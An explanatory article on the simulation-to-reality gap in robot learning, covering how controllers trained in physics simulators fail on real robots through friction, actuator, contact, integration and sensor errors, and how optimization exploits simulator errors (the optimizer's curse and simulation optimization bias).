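# The simulation-to-reality gap in robot learning as a failure of model-world correspondence

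## Learning to control a robot inside a simulator

A robot simulator is a program that computes how a modelled robot and its surroundings change over time. Its physics engine, such as MuJoCo or PhysX, calculates motion, contact and friction. Engineers use simulators to test designs and, since the 1990s, have also used them to produce the controllers that make robots move. A training program tries many ways of controlling the simulated robot, scores each by a rule the designer wrote, and keeps those that score well. Engineers then copy the resulting controller onto the physical robot.

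Controllers trained in a simulator often work on physical robots. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, describes how such controllers have enabled legged robots to cross rough ground and racing drones to beat human champions. But controllers also often do worse on the physical robot than they did in simulation, or fail outright. Roboticists call this the simulation-to-reality, or "sim-to-real", problem.

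The simulation-to-reality gap is of interest beyond robotics. A simulator is a formal model in which everything, including the goal, consists of variables and rules for updating them. Training finds behaviour that succeeds in the model, but the same behaviour may fail in the world. This is unusually easy to check with a robot, because people can see whether it walks or falls over.

### Why train in simulation at all

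Physical robots are slow, expensive and breakable, and they need someone to supervise them. In *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Shi says that simulated data is cheap, fast and safe to collect, and that it spares the robot wear. Simulated data also comes with labels, such as the exact friction under each foot, which a simulator stores but nobody can read off on a real hillside. Aljalbout and colleagues add that a simulated experiment can be repeated from exactly the same start.

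Speed has become the most striking advantage of training in simulation. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a paper on NVIDIA's current robot-learning framework, reports that the framework's predecessor, Isaac Gym, cut training times from days to hours by moving the physics onto graphics processors (GPUs). Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoids to walk on rough terrain in 15 minutes on a single consumer GPU, and ran the trained policies on two models of physical robot. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, took the walking task from that group's released code and reached its target in about 46 seconds, excluding start-up, with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel and four data-centre GPUs. They have so far tested their policies only in simulation.

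Cutting training time from fifteen minutes to one is useful because engineers have to train a controller repeatedly. Seo and colleagues describe the usual routine, in which engineers train a controller, put it on the robot, discover something the simulator got wrong, correct the simulator, and train again from the beginning. Each round still requires a test on the physical robot, and faster training lets engineers get to that test sooner.

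### A block that should slide 50 centimetres

A very small case contains most of the problem. A robot arm strikes a block lying on a table, and the designer wants the block to slide and come to rest on a mark 50 cm away. Friction slows the block at a constant rate μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between block and table and g is 9.81 m/s². If the block leaves the arm at speed v, it stops when friction has used up its energy of motion: ½mv² = μmgd. The mass m cancels, and the sliding distance is

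$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

Suppose the designer sets μ = 0.4 in the simulator. Training then settles on v = 1.98 m/s, and the simulated block stops on the mark. The real table happens to be smoother, with μ = 0.3. The same strike sends the real block 67 cm. (The speed that would have worked is 1.72 m/s.)

The training worked perfectly here. The failure is easier to locate if we distinguish the designer's goal, the contents of the model and the physical objects on the table. The designer wants a particular piece of wood to end up in a particular place. The model contains numbers for a position, a speed and a coefficient, and the simulated task is complete when the position variable equals 50 cm. The real block and surface behave the same way whatever anyone has typed into the simulator.

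A variable's *referent* is the thing in the world it stands for. The physical block's position is the referent of the model's position variable, and the slipperiness of the actual table is the referent of μ. *Model-world correspondence* is the match of a model's variables and behaviour to those physical things. In the example, every variable has a referent, but one variable has the wrong value. Shi distinguishes this parametric mismatch from a non-parametric one, in which the simulator leaves out an effect altogether, as this one would if the real table had a slight tilt.

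The robot was trained using only the simulator's numbers, but the designer wanted it to work with real wood. What it learned would transfer only if those numbers matched the wood, which the designer assumed when entering the value 0.4.

### The same thing in symbols

The standard terms for describing such tasks in robot learning come from the theory of sequential decisions. Aljalbout and colleagues present them as parts of a partially observable Markov decision process, and the block example can illustrate each one.

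The *state* $s_t$ is everything about the robot and its surroundings at time $t$ that affects what happens next, such as the angles of the arm and the position and speed of the block. An *action* $a_t$ is a command to the robot, such as a swing at a given speed. The *transition function* $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. In a simulator, the physics engine determines these probabilities in place of real-world physics.

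A robot observes the state only through its sensors. They give it an *observation* $z_t$, such as a camera image, which depends on the state through an observation model $\mathcal{O}(z_t \mid s_t)$. The *policy* $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Formally, it acts on a belief $b_t$, a probability distribution over states that the robot updates from its past observations and actions. In practice, the policy often uses a short list of features from the raw sensor readings instead of the belief.

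The *reward* $\mathcal{R}(s_t, a_t)$ is the number that the policy receives at each step. For the block, let it be zero until the block stops, and then minus the number of centimetres between block and mark. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, it comes to

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

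Chance affects what happens, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over such runs.

The choice of discount matters. Seo and colleagues found that γ = 0.97 suited simple walking, so a reward fifty steps ahead counts for about a fifth of an immediate one. They used 0.99 for longer imitated movements such as dances. The block example has a single score at the end, so the calculation can omit the discount.

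### Two kinds of optimizer

Reinforcement learning begins with a network, called the policy, whose weights are roughly random. The training program runs the policy in many simulated copies of the robot at once, varies the actions a little, and records the rewards that follow. It then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more total reward more likely, and repeats the process. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, discards each batch of data after learning from it, while the FastSAC method of Seo and colleagues stores and reuses old data. Seo and colleagues' walking reward has fewer than ten terms, where earlier designs often had more than twenty. The simulated humanoid gains reward for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, for lifting its feet to a set height, and for every time step on which it has not fallen. It loses reward for extreme joint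 positions, crossed feet, a leaning torso, and jerky commands. A fifth of the commands are for zero speed so that the robot also learns to stand still.

Artificial evolution keeps a population of controllers, gives each a fitness score, and replaces weak ones with mutated and recombined copies of strong ones, without computing a direction of improvement. *Noise and the reality gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) describes an early example, in which small neural networks were evolved to steer a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. For obstacle avoidance, fitness rose with wheel speed and fell if the robot kept veering to one side. A run started with 64 random networks and took 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials each. A workstation of the time simulated these eleven or so hours of driving in some 40 minutes.

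Both procedures are *optimizers*, which search for a policy with a high score, whether that score is called return or fitness. When the search runs entirely in simulation, its only evidence is the simulator's numbers. If the program uses 0.4 where the real value is 0.3, further training will not reveal the error. An optimizer can also find a *simulator exploit*, a behaviour that scores well only because of an error or omission in the simulator.

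### The reality gap and the performance gap

People use "reality gap" both for the difference between a simulator and the world and for the drop in a robot's performance outside the simulator. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019), for example, defines it as a discrepancy in performance. Aljalbout and colleagues give each its own name and formula, and the distinction is worth keeping.

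The *reality gap* is a relation between two environments, the simulated one $\mathcal{M}_s$ and the real one $\mathcal{M}_r$. Its two main parts are the *dynamics gap* and the *perception gap*:

$$G_{\text{dyn}}(\mathcal{M}_s, \mathcal{M}_r) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}}(\mathcal{M}_s, \mathcal{M}_r) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\left[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

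The dynamics gap is the average difference between the next state the simulator predicts and the one that actually follows, taken over states and actions that occur in the real environment. The perception gap is the same kind of average for what the sensors deliver in a given state. The survey does not specify D, the measure of difference. For the block, D could be the error in predicted speed after a hundredth of a second. Simulated friction slows the block by 3.9 cm/s in that time and real friction slows it by 2.9 cm/s, so the simulator is wrong by about 1 cm/s at every step of the slide. The formula also does not specify which behaviour produces the real states and actions, so anyone computing the gap has to choose one.

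The *performance gap* belongs to a particular policy. Write $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy π in environment $\mathcal{M}$. Then

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\mathcal{M}_s, \mathcal{M}_r, \pi) = \left|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\right|.$$

Four policies for the block show how far apart the two quantities can be. The friction values are 0.4 and 0.3 in every row.

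| Policy | Distance in simulator (cm) | Distance on table (cm) | Simulated return | Real return | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike at 1.98 m/s | 50 | 66.7 | 0 | −16.7 | 16.7 |
| Strike at 1.72 m/s | 37.5 | 50 | −12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Push the block slowly to the mark | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the block alone | 0 | 0 | −50 | −50 | 0 |

The slow push has no performance gap, even though the simulator is just as wrong about friction as before, because the block never slides freely and so the error doesn't affect the result. The strike at 1.72 m/s is right for the real table but has a sizeable gap, and an optimizer in this simulator would reject it because the simulated block stops short. The last row shows a problem with the measure itself. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimizing the performance gap, and a robot that does nothing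 meets that objective if it is read literally. A small gap is useful only when the return on the real robot is also high.

They are still right that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can be robust to the differences. Experiments with a four-legged robot support this. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) describes controllers with just two adjustable parameters, few enough to map the distance walked in ten seconds across the whole range, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The two maps look very different, and in one corner the simulated robot walks far while the real one covers little distance. Yet many controllers cover more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits.

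Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) report in *20 Years of Reality Gap* that the fitness of the best controller from simulation differed by more than 100% when they moved it to a quadruped. The difference was under 10% for high-performing controllers that they had also selected for predicted transfer, using a few tests on the real robot. They had steered the search towards behaviours that the physics engine already simulated well, without making the engine more accurate.

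### Where the term comes from

Concern about the simulation-to-reality gap predates the term. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), a paper for the first European Conference on Artificial Life, Brooks thought it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well in simulation would fail completely on real robots. He argued that real dynamics were very hard to simulate and that real sensors gave at best a fuzzy approximation of what they appeared to measure.

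Jakobi and colleagues tested this pessimism. They built their Khepera simulation from measurements of the real robot and evolved controllers under three conditions: no random noise in the simulated sensors and motors, noise at the level they had measured, and noise with twice that spread. They ran each of two tasks five times under each condition, for a total of thirty runs. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the robot and gave each a score out of ten for how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

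Controllers from the simulation with measured noise did best, averaging 8.0 for obstacle avoidance and 7.8 for seeking a light. The averages were 6.2 and 5.6 without noise, and 6.8 and 5.4 with doubled noise. The experimenters assigned these marks subjectively over five runs each, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but individual cases make the pattern believable. One controller from the noise-free simulation circled the arena by always turning exactly ninety degrees, which the physical robot could never quite do, and it hit things as a result. The experiments gave only inconclusive support to the idea that adding extra noise might mask a simulator's faults, but the idea anticipates *domain randomization*, the practice of training one policy across many randomly varied simulators.

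The paper is the usual reference for the term "reality gap"; Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis cite it together with a 1997 paper by Jakobi. Jakobi and colleagues were more hopeful about simulation than Brooks, concluding that it could produce controllers that behaved almost identically on the real robot, at least in simple cases. For more complex interactions, they still thought evolution on physical hardware was necessary. They suspected that Brooks had been thinking of rather different machines, and conceded that the Khepera, which has very accurate motors, was probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

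## Where simulated physics departs from the physical robot

The Khepera of the 1995 experiments was easy to simulate because it had two accurate motors and ran on a flat floor. A walking robot has a dozen or more motors, gears with play in them, and feet that hit and leave the ground several times a second. Its simulator advances in steps of a few thousandths of a second, and every stage of a step leaves out something about the physical robot. The program turns the latest command into torques at the joints, works out how the linked parts move, finds which surfaces touch and what forces act there, and updates every speed and position. It then generates the sensor readings on which the policy bases its next command.

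### The motor

Suppose the policy commands a knee to straighten. Policies usually send a target angle, and a low-level controller on the joint converts it into a torque, often by the rule

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q$ is the present angle, $\dot q$ is its rate of change, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are constants. In most simulators the motor then produces this torque immediately and exactly. Aljalbout and colleagues list what happens in a physical joint instead.

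The torque arrives late because the motor takes time to respond and the electronics that drive it add further delay. A knee turning at 10 radians per second moves nearly 6 degrees in 10 milliseconds, so a torque that is 10 milliseconds late acts on a leg in a different posture. Gears also have *backlash*, the play between their teeth. When the motor reverses, the leg does not follow until the motor has turned through this gap and the teeth meet on the other side.

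The battery's voltage drops when the motors draw a heavy current, which reduces the maximum torque they can produce. A 25-volt battery with an internal resistance of 0.05 ohms loses 3 volts, or 12%, at 60 amps. In a jumping robot, this drop comes when the motors need to produce the most torque. Simulators rarely include a battery, partly because its behaviour also depends on temperature, age and recent use.

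The manufacturer's firmware may also filter the command, limit how fast it can change, or cap the current to protect the motor. Vendors usually restrict access to this code, so engineers often cannot copy it into the simulator.

Fitting a model to the joint's recorded behaviour removes part of the error. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, fitted inertia and friction for a seven-joint robot arm and then replayed recorded movements in simulation. The root-mean-square position error was about one degree or less at every joint, but the torque at the second joint was still off by as much as 2.2 newton-metres. That torque error may not matter when an arm moves through empty air, but it matters more when the arm has to press on something.

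### The links

Once the program has the torques, it solves an equation of motion for the whole robot:

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + b(q,\dot q) = u + J^{\mathsf T} f.$$

Here $q$ now includes the joint angles and the body's position, $M$ describes how mass is distributed, $b$ combines gravity and the effects of rotation, and $u$ is the motor torques. The contact forces are $f$, and $J^{\mathsf T}$ converts them into their effect on each joint.

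Without the contact forces, the rigid-body equation of motion is the most dependable part of the simulator. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, note that current algorithms solve it in a few microseconds, even for a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom. But the equation assumes perfectly rigid links, and real ones bend and vibrate under load.

A simulation's accuracy also depends on how the engineer models the robot. Cassie, a two-legged robot, has rods in its legs that form closed loops. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) uses a model of Cassie that includes the rods in the physics engine MuJoCo. Drake, another engine, did not natively support such loops at the time, so its model replaced the rods with lumps of mass and a stiff spring. The paper leaves a third engine, Bullet, out of the Cassie tests because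 it had no built-in way to represent the inertia of the spinning motors and gearboxes, which affects Cassie's motion considerably.

### Stick, slip and impact

Contact forces come from atoms that repel one another and from microscopic bumps that adhere, deform and interlock. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* that nobody can simulate these processes directly at the scale of a robot. Contact models reproduce only their effects, by keeping surfaces from passing through each other and making sliding use up energy.

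The usual law of friction is Coulomb's. If $f_n$ is the force pressing two surfaces together and $f_t$ the friction force along them, then

$$\|f_t\| \le \mu f_n.$$

While the surfaces stick, friction takes whatever value below this limit prevents motion. When they slide, it equals the limit and opposes the sliding. A one-kilogram block on a table with μ = 0.4 has a limit of 3.9 newtons. If someone pushes it sideways with 2 newtons, friction is also 2 newtons and the block stays put. If they push with 5 newtons, the block slides and friction is 3.9 newtons.

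This is awkward for a program, because a block at rest may be experiencing any friction force up to 3.9 newtons in any direction. The speed alone does not determine the force. The same difficulty arises perpendicular to the surface, where a rule called the Signorini condition applies:

$$0 \le f_n \perp v_n \ge 0.$$

Surfaces in contact can push on each other but not pull, and they can separate but not pass into each other. They cannot push and separate at the same time, so the floor exerts no force on a foot that is leaving it.

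Each contact point sticks, slides or lifts off, and each case has its own equations. To choose the right equations, the program needs the speeds at the end of the time step, which it is still trying to calculate. The contacts also affect one another through the robot's body, so the program has to find the right combination of cases. Four feet on the ground have 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations, and a hand touching an object at ten points has 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Different sets of contact forces may also produce the same motion, just as a four-legged table can stand still with its weight split among its legs in different proportions.

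Impacts change speed suddenly, and simulators often summarize a collision in one number, the coefficient of restitution, which sets how fast the surfaces separate relative to how fast they met. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes how, on physical robots, surfaces that should meet all at once touch at slightly different moments, and the impact makes the machine vibrate. The motion just afterwards therefore varies unpredictably from one repetition to the next.

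### What the engines give up

Physics engines solve a simplified version of the contact problem to get an answer quickly. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), developers built ODE, Bullet and PhysX mainly for animation and games, where motion has to look plausible. MuJoCo and the newer version of Drake were built for robotics, but they also approximate contact. Le Lidec and colleagues classify the approximations by the rule each one breaks.

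| Approximation | Engines | What it gives up | Effect on a sliding cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the circular friction limit with a square one | Bullet, ODE, PhysX, DART | Equal friction in all directions | Drifts sideways |
| Relax the contact rules into a convex problem, which has no false optima | MuJoCo, newer Drake | No force between separating surfaces | Lifts off the surface and bounces |
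| Restore the Signorini condition, contact by contact | RaiSim | Friction exactly opposed to the sliding | Slides too fast |

A square limit allows √2 times the correct friction along its diagonals, or 41% too much. Under the convex approximation, a sliding object floats at a height equal to μ times its speed times the time step. For the block in the previous section, sliding at 1.98 m/s with μ = 0.4 and a time step of 2 milliseconds, the gap is 1.6 millimetres. Le Lidec and colleagues say that roboticists still disagree about whether this gap is harmful, since smaller time steps shrink it.

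They rebuilt the solvers inside one program, so that only the treatment of contact differed, and ran a walking controller for Solo-12, a small quadruped. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the feet mostly stuck, and the choice of contact model hardly affected walking speed. On ground with 10 cm of roughness and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the feet slipped, and the speeds under different contact models soon diverged. The tests were all simulated and used the full set of contact laws as the standard, so they measure how far the engines depart from Coulomb's law, but not how accurately that law describes a real floor.

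### Soft and hard contact

MuJoCo and PhysX also differ in how they treat overlapping bodies. Overlaps happen constantly because the simulators check for contact only at intervals. MuJoCo uses soft contact, which lets the bodies overlap a little and pushes them apart over several steps, somewhat like a damped spring. PhysX uses hard contact and separates them within a single step, unless that would exceed a maximum speed that the user can set.

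Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, put a simulated can into a basket at 300 slightly different resting positions in PhysX and MuJoCo, with no robot present. Many of the overlaps between can and basket were false contacts, which a later section on benchmarks covers, but the test still shows how each engine responds to an overlap. With the settings of a popular benchmark, PhysX removed the overlap in about 2.6 milliseconds and threw the can out in 91% of cases, typically at almost 9 m/s. MuJoCo's default setting took about 39 milliseconds and threw the can in 5% of cases. The settings mattered as much as the engine. With a stiffer contact, MuJoCo threw the can in 42% of cases, and with the separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s, PhysX threw it in none.

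Soft contact also introduces errors. MuJoCo's developers chose it to make the equations easier to solve, and Le Lidec and colleagues point out that its softness is not derived from any material, though real materials do give under pressure. The softness also extends to friction, so an object that should stick can creep.

A test in *GS-Playground* (2026), by the developers of a rival engine, suggests how much this can matter for grasping. A simulated arm gripped a cube, a ball or a bottle and shook it hard, 90 times in each configuration. The arm kept its grip in at most 4 of the 90 trials in MuJoCo, 60 in Isaac Sim (which uses PhysX) and Genesis, and all 90 in the developers' own engine running on a CPU. They did not repeat the test with a physical arm, so the results show that the engines disagree but not which is right.

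### Simulators against recorded impacts

Acosta and colleagues made the comparison with physical objects. They took recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table and reproduced each toss in Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet from the same starting state. For each engine they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the recordings. The version of Drake they used treated contact as a stiff nonlinear spring with damping. These were the average errors at the best settings:

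| Engine | Position error (cm) | Rotation error (degrees) | Best-fitting μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 | 16.5 | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 | 21.7 | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 1.5 | 16.5 | 0.36 |

This result is quite good for a tumbling cube, and Acosta and colleagues stress the success. But the rotation errors varied widely, because no engine reproduced bouncing well. In some tosses, the real cube bounced and settled on a different face while the simulated one slid.

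Drake and MuJoCo both closely reproduced the vertical speed of Cassie's pelvis in simulations of 22 recorded jumps, even during the impact, and a wide range of contact settings worked. The simulations covered only the 50 milliseconds around landing. Both engines did worst when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet. The simulated robot twisted too sharply, possibly because the engines represent contact as points, while a real foot touches over an area and can resist twisting.

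This test was favourable to the simulators for two reasons. The researchers fed them the torques measured at Cassie's motors instead of those the controller had commanded, which removed the actuator delays from the comparison. They also tuned each engine to the recordings.

In the newest comparison, *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,560 motion-capture recordings across 22 kinds of experiment, including colliding balls, sliding cubes, flung cloth and squeezed foam. They measured the friction, bounce and stiffness of the materials separately, entered those values in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, and left the other settings at their defaults rather than tuning them. They simulated 14 of the 22 kinds of experiment, and no engine was accurate on all of them. The largest errors came in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and the deformation of solid objects. Newton used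 MuJoCo for the rigid objects and Isaac Sim used PhysX, so the result covers both soft and hard contact.

Together, the two studies suggest that an engineer can tune a physics engine to reproduce a particular kind of impact fairly well, but that measured material properties alone are unlikely to be enough.

### Energy from a coarse time step

A physical foot moves continuously, while a program moves it in jumps. Most simulation frameworks, according to Beker and colleagues, use a method called symplectic Euler. It calculates the new speed from the current acceleration and then the new position from the new speed:

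$$v^{+} = v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad x^{+} = x + v^{+}\,\Delta t.$$

If a physical one-kilogram foot hit the floor at 1 m/s, and the floor acted as a stiff spring that pushed back with 50,000 newtons per metre of depth, the foot would rebound at 1 m/s. This ignores gravity and damping.

Now simulate it in steps of 10 milliseconds. At the start of the first step the foot is only just touching, so no force acts and it sinks 1 cm. In the second step the spring pushes with 500 newtons for the full 10 milliseconds:

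$$v^{+} = -1 + \frac{500}{1}\times 0.01 = +4\ \text{m/s}.$$

The foot arrives with half a joule of energy and leaves with eight because the program applies the spring's initial force for the whole step, when the force should fall as the foot rises. With steps of 1 millisecond, the same calculation gives a rebound of 1.00 m/s but requires ten times as many steps.

The simpler explicit Euler method, which updates the position with the old speed, adds energy even in gentle motion. For a mass oscillating on a spring at ω radians per second, every step multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²Δt². With ω = 20 and 10-millisecond steps, the energy grows 4% per step and about fiftyfold in one second. Karl Sims's simulated swimming creatures of the 1990s, which the next section describes, used this kind of numerical error to propel themselves.

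Engines add damping and better integration methods to prevent such errors, and mostly succeed. But *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026), which promotes a competing method, describes a case in MuJoCo where a block struck at an angle sank repeatedly into the ground and rapidly gained kinetic energy. Too long a time step can also make a grasp fail. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes an older comparison in which simulated grasps failed once the step was lengthened beyond its stable range. Users may not notice the underlying fault because, according to the survey, the contact sensor in Isaac Lab reports force, duration and an average contact point, but not how accurate the contact was.

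### The sensors

At the end of the step, the simulator generates the readings the policy will receive. Aljalbout and colleagues report that these are usually cleaner than readings from real sensors. Simulated cameras often lack lens flare and the distortion that fast motion causes in real images. Simulated depth cameras often omit the gaps real ones leave at the edges of objects. Readings that take time to reach a real robot's computer may arrive instantly in simulation.

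Simulators usually add sensor noise as independent random errors of a fixed size. Real errors depend on temperature, motion and lighting, and they persist from one reading to the next. Averaging 100 readings of a joint angle reduces independent errors of about 1 degree to about 0.1 degrees, but it doesn't reduce a 1-degree drift that affects every reading. A policy that has learned to smooth out independent errors has therefore not learned to handle persistent ones.

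### A wrong value, a wrong law and a missing variable

A simulator computes the next state from the current state $s$ and action $a$ as $s^{+} = f_\theta(s, a)$, where θ is the set of numbers an engineer can adjust, such as masses and friction coefficients. A simulator can be wrong because θ is wrong, because the formula $f$ is wrong, or because the state $s$ omits something that affects the outcome, and adjusting θ fixes only the first kind of error.

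The block slid 67 cm instead of 50 because the simulator had the wrong value for the table's coefficient of friction, μ. Entering the true value corrects every strike.

Suppose instead that the table is slightly sticky, so that friction rises with speed as μ(v) = 0.2 + 0.1v, with v in metres per second. A simulator with a constant μ now has the *wrong law*. A strike at 2 m/s sends the real block 62.6 cm, and the engineer can match that exactly by setting μ to 0.326. But at 1 m/s this setting predicts 15.6 cm, and the real block travels 19.3 cm. Setting μ to 0.264 corrects the prediction for the gentle strike but no longer matches the hard one, so no constant μ fits both.

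Measurements of physical contact show the same pattern. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) reports that fitting MuJoCo's contact settings to recorded motion cut the average trajectory error on test recordings from 1.14 to 0.73. The paper attributes the remaining error to the contact model itself.

A simulation with a *missing variable* will be wrong even if its formulas are perfect. A motor weakens as it warms up, gears wear, and a cable trailing from the arm pulls on it differently depending on how it lies. If the simulated state leaves out temperature, wear and the cable, two moments that are identical in the simulation can lead to different results on the robot. An engineer can lower the simulated motor's strength to match the real motor at its average temperature, but the simulated motor will then be too weak when the real one is cold and too strong after the real one has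 worked for an hour.

Whether an error comes from a missing variable or a wrong value depends on how the simulator is written. A simulator with no battery model leaves out battery sag, the drop in voltage under load. Once a programmer adds a battery, its resistance becomes a value that can be wrong. Adding it takes new code and new measurements, and someone must first notice that the battery is missing.

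The kinds of error are also easy to confuse, because changing a parameter's value can partly hide a wrong law. Acosta and colleagues measured the friction of their acrylic cube by tilting the table and got μ = 0.18, but the best-fitting values for the same cube and table ranged from about half that in Drake to twice that in Bullet. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine may need a different value to make up for effects that its contact model leaves out. Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017) had met the same problem in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, where they fitted six contact models to recorded impacts and found the resulting parameters hard to interpret physically.

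A μ fitted this way is a setting that makes one engine's output come out right. It no longer describes how slippery the table is, and it may not work in another engine. Yang and colleagues fitted the properties of several objects in MuJoCo and then used the same values for the same objects in PhysX, where they had to adapt the contact and damping settings to recover three of the recorded tasks.

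## How optimization finds and uses a simulator's errors

An engineer can tune a physics engine until its average error on recorded movements is small. Training a policy in that simulator then produces movements that nobody recorded and keeps the ones with the highest simulated scores. Good control raises the score, but so does any simulator error that happens to help. The policies left at the end of training therefore tend to be ones whose performance the simulator overestimates by an unusually large amount.

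### The best of a thousand policies

A policy's simulated score is its real score plus the simulator's error about it:

$$S = R + E.$$

Suppose a program uses a simulator to compare 1,000 policies. Their real scores, measured relative to the average policy, follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The simulator's errors have the same distribution and are independent of the real scores. The simulator is therefore right on average, but for a typical policy it is off by about 8 points, as often too low as too high.

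The variances add, so the simulated scores have a standard deviation of √(100 + 100) = 14.1. The highest of 1,000 values from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning policy has a simulated score of about 3.24 × 14.1 = 46.

When two independent normal quantities add up to a known total, the expected share of each equals its share of the variance:

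$$\mathbb{E}[E \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,S.$$

In this example the share is one half, so the winner's expected real score and expected error are both 23. That error is almost three times the typical error. The chance that the simulator underrates the winner is about one in a thousand.

The same calculation works for other numbers of policies and other sizes of error:

| Policies compared | Spread of errors | Winner's simulated score | Winner's real score | Winner's error | Best real score in the set |
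|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 15.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 32.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 68.8 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 48.6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 36.2 | 29.0 | 7.2 | 32.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 72.5 | 14.5 | 58.0 | 32.4 |

Choosing by simulated score still works here, since the chosen policy's real score of 23 beats about 99% of the policies. Comparing more policies raises that real score further, but the overestimate grows just as fast, and some other policy in the set would have done better on the real robot. Selection misses that policy because the simulator's errors vary between policies. If the simulator overrated every policy by exactly 20 points, the forecasts would be wrong but the best policy would still rank first.

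Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in a 2006 paper. They showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. They proposed shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example, halving every simulated score gives a correct forecast of 23 for the winner, but the scores stay in the same order, so the same policy still wins. To know that one half is the right factor, an engineer has to measure how large the simulator's errors are by testing on the real robot.

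Normally distributed errors are a mild case, because very large ones are very rare. Suppose instead that the simulator is exactly right about 999 of the 1,000 policies and overrates the other, picked at random, by 200 points. Its average error is only 0.2 points, but more searching now makes the robot worse. A program that compares all 1,000 policies will choose the overrated one, whose expected real score is 0, no better than a random pick. A program that tries only ten has a 99% chance of missing it and will typically end up about 15 points above the mean.

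Training programs usually change one policy step by step, in whatever direction raises the simulated score, rather than comparing a fixed list of policies. The slope of the simulated score is the slope of the real score plus the slope of the error. At the policy that is best in reality, the slope of the real score is zero, provided the score varies smoothly. Any remaining slope comes from the error, and following it leads away from the best policy. Similarly, training in the first section's simulator would move away from the strike that was right for the real block.

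### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define this effect for simulators whose physical parameters are uncertain. Write $J_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy π in a simulator with parameters θ. A program draws n sets of parameters at random and looks for the policy with the best average return across them:

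$$\hat J_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_{\theta_i}(\pi).$$

The *simulation optimization bias* is the average score the program reports for its winner, minus the best score that any single policy can reach over the whole range of parameters:

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[J_\theta(\pi)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The best policy for whichever simulators the program draws scores at least as well on them as any policy fixed in advance. A fixed policy's average score over all possible draws is its expected return. So the reported score is, on average, at least as high as the expected return of every fixed policy, including the best one.

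The block example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose the friction coefficient is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.4, and the return is minus the distance from the mark in centimetres. A designer who draws one value can always find a strike that is perfect for it, so the reported return is always 0. The best compromise between the two values is a strike at 1.72 m/s, which stops the block on the mark if the coefficient is 0.3 and 12.5 cm short if it is 0.4. Its average return is −6.25, so the bias is 6.25 cm. With two draws, the values match half the time, and the reported return is again 0. When they differ, the program finds the compromise. The average reported return falls to about −3.1, which halves the bias.

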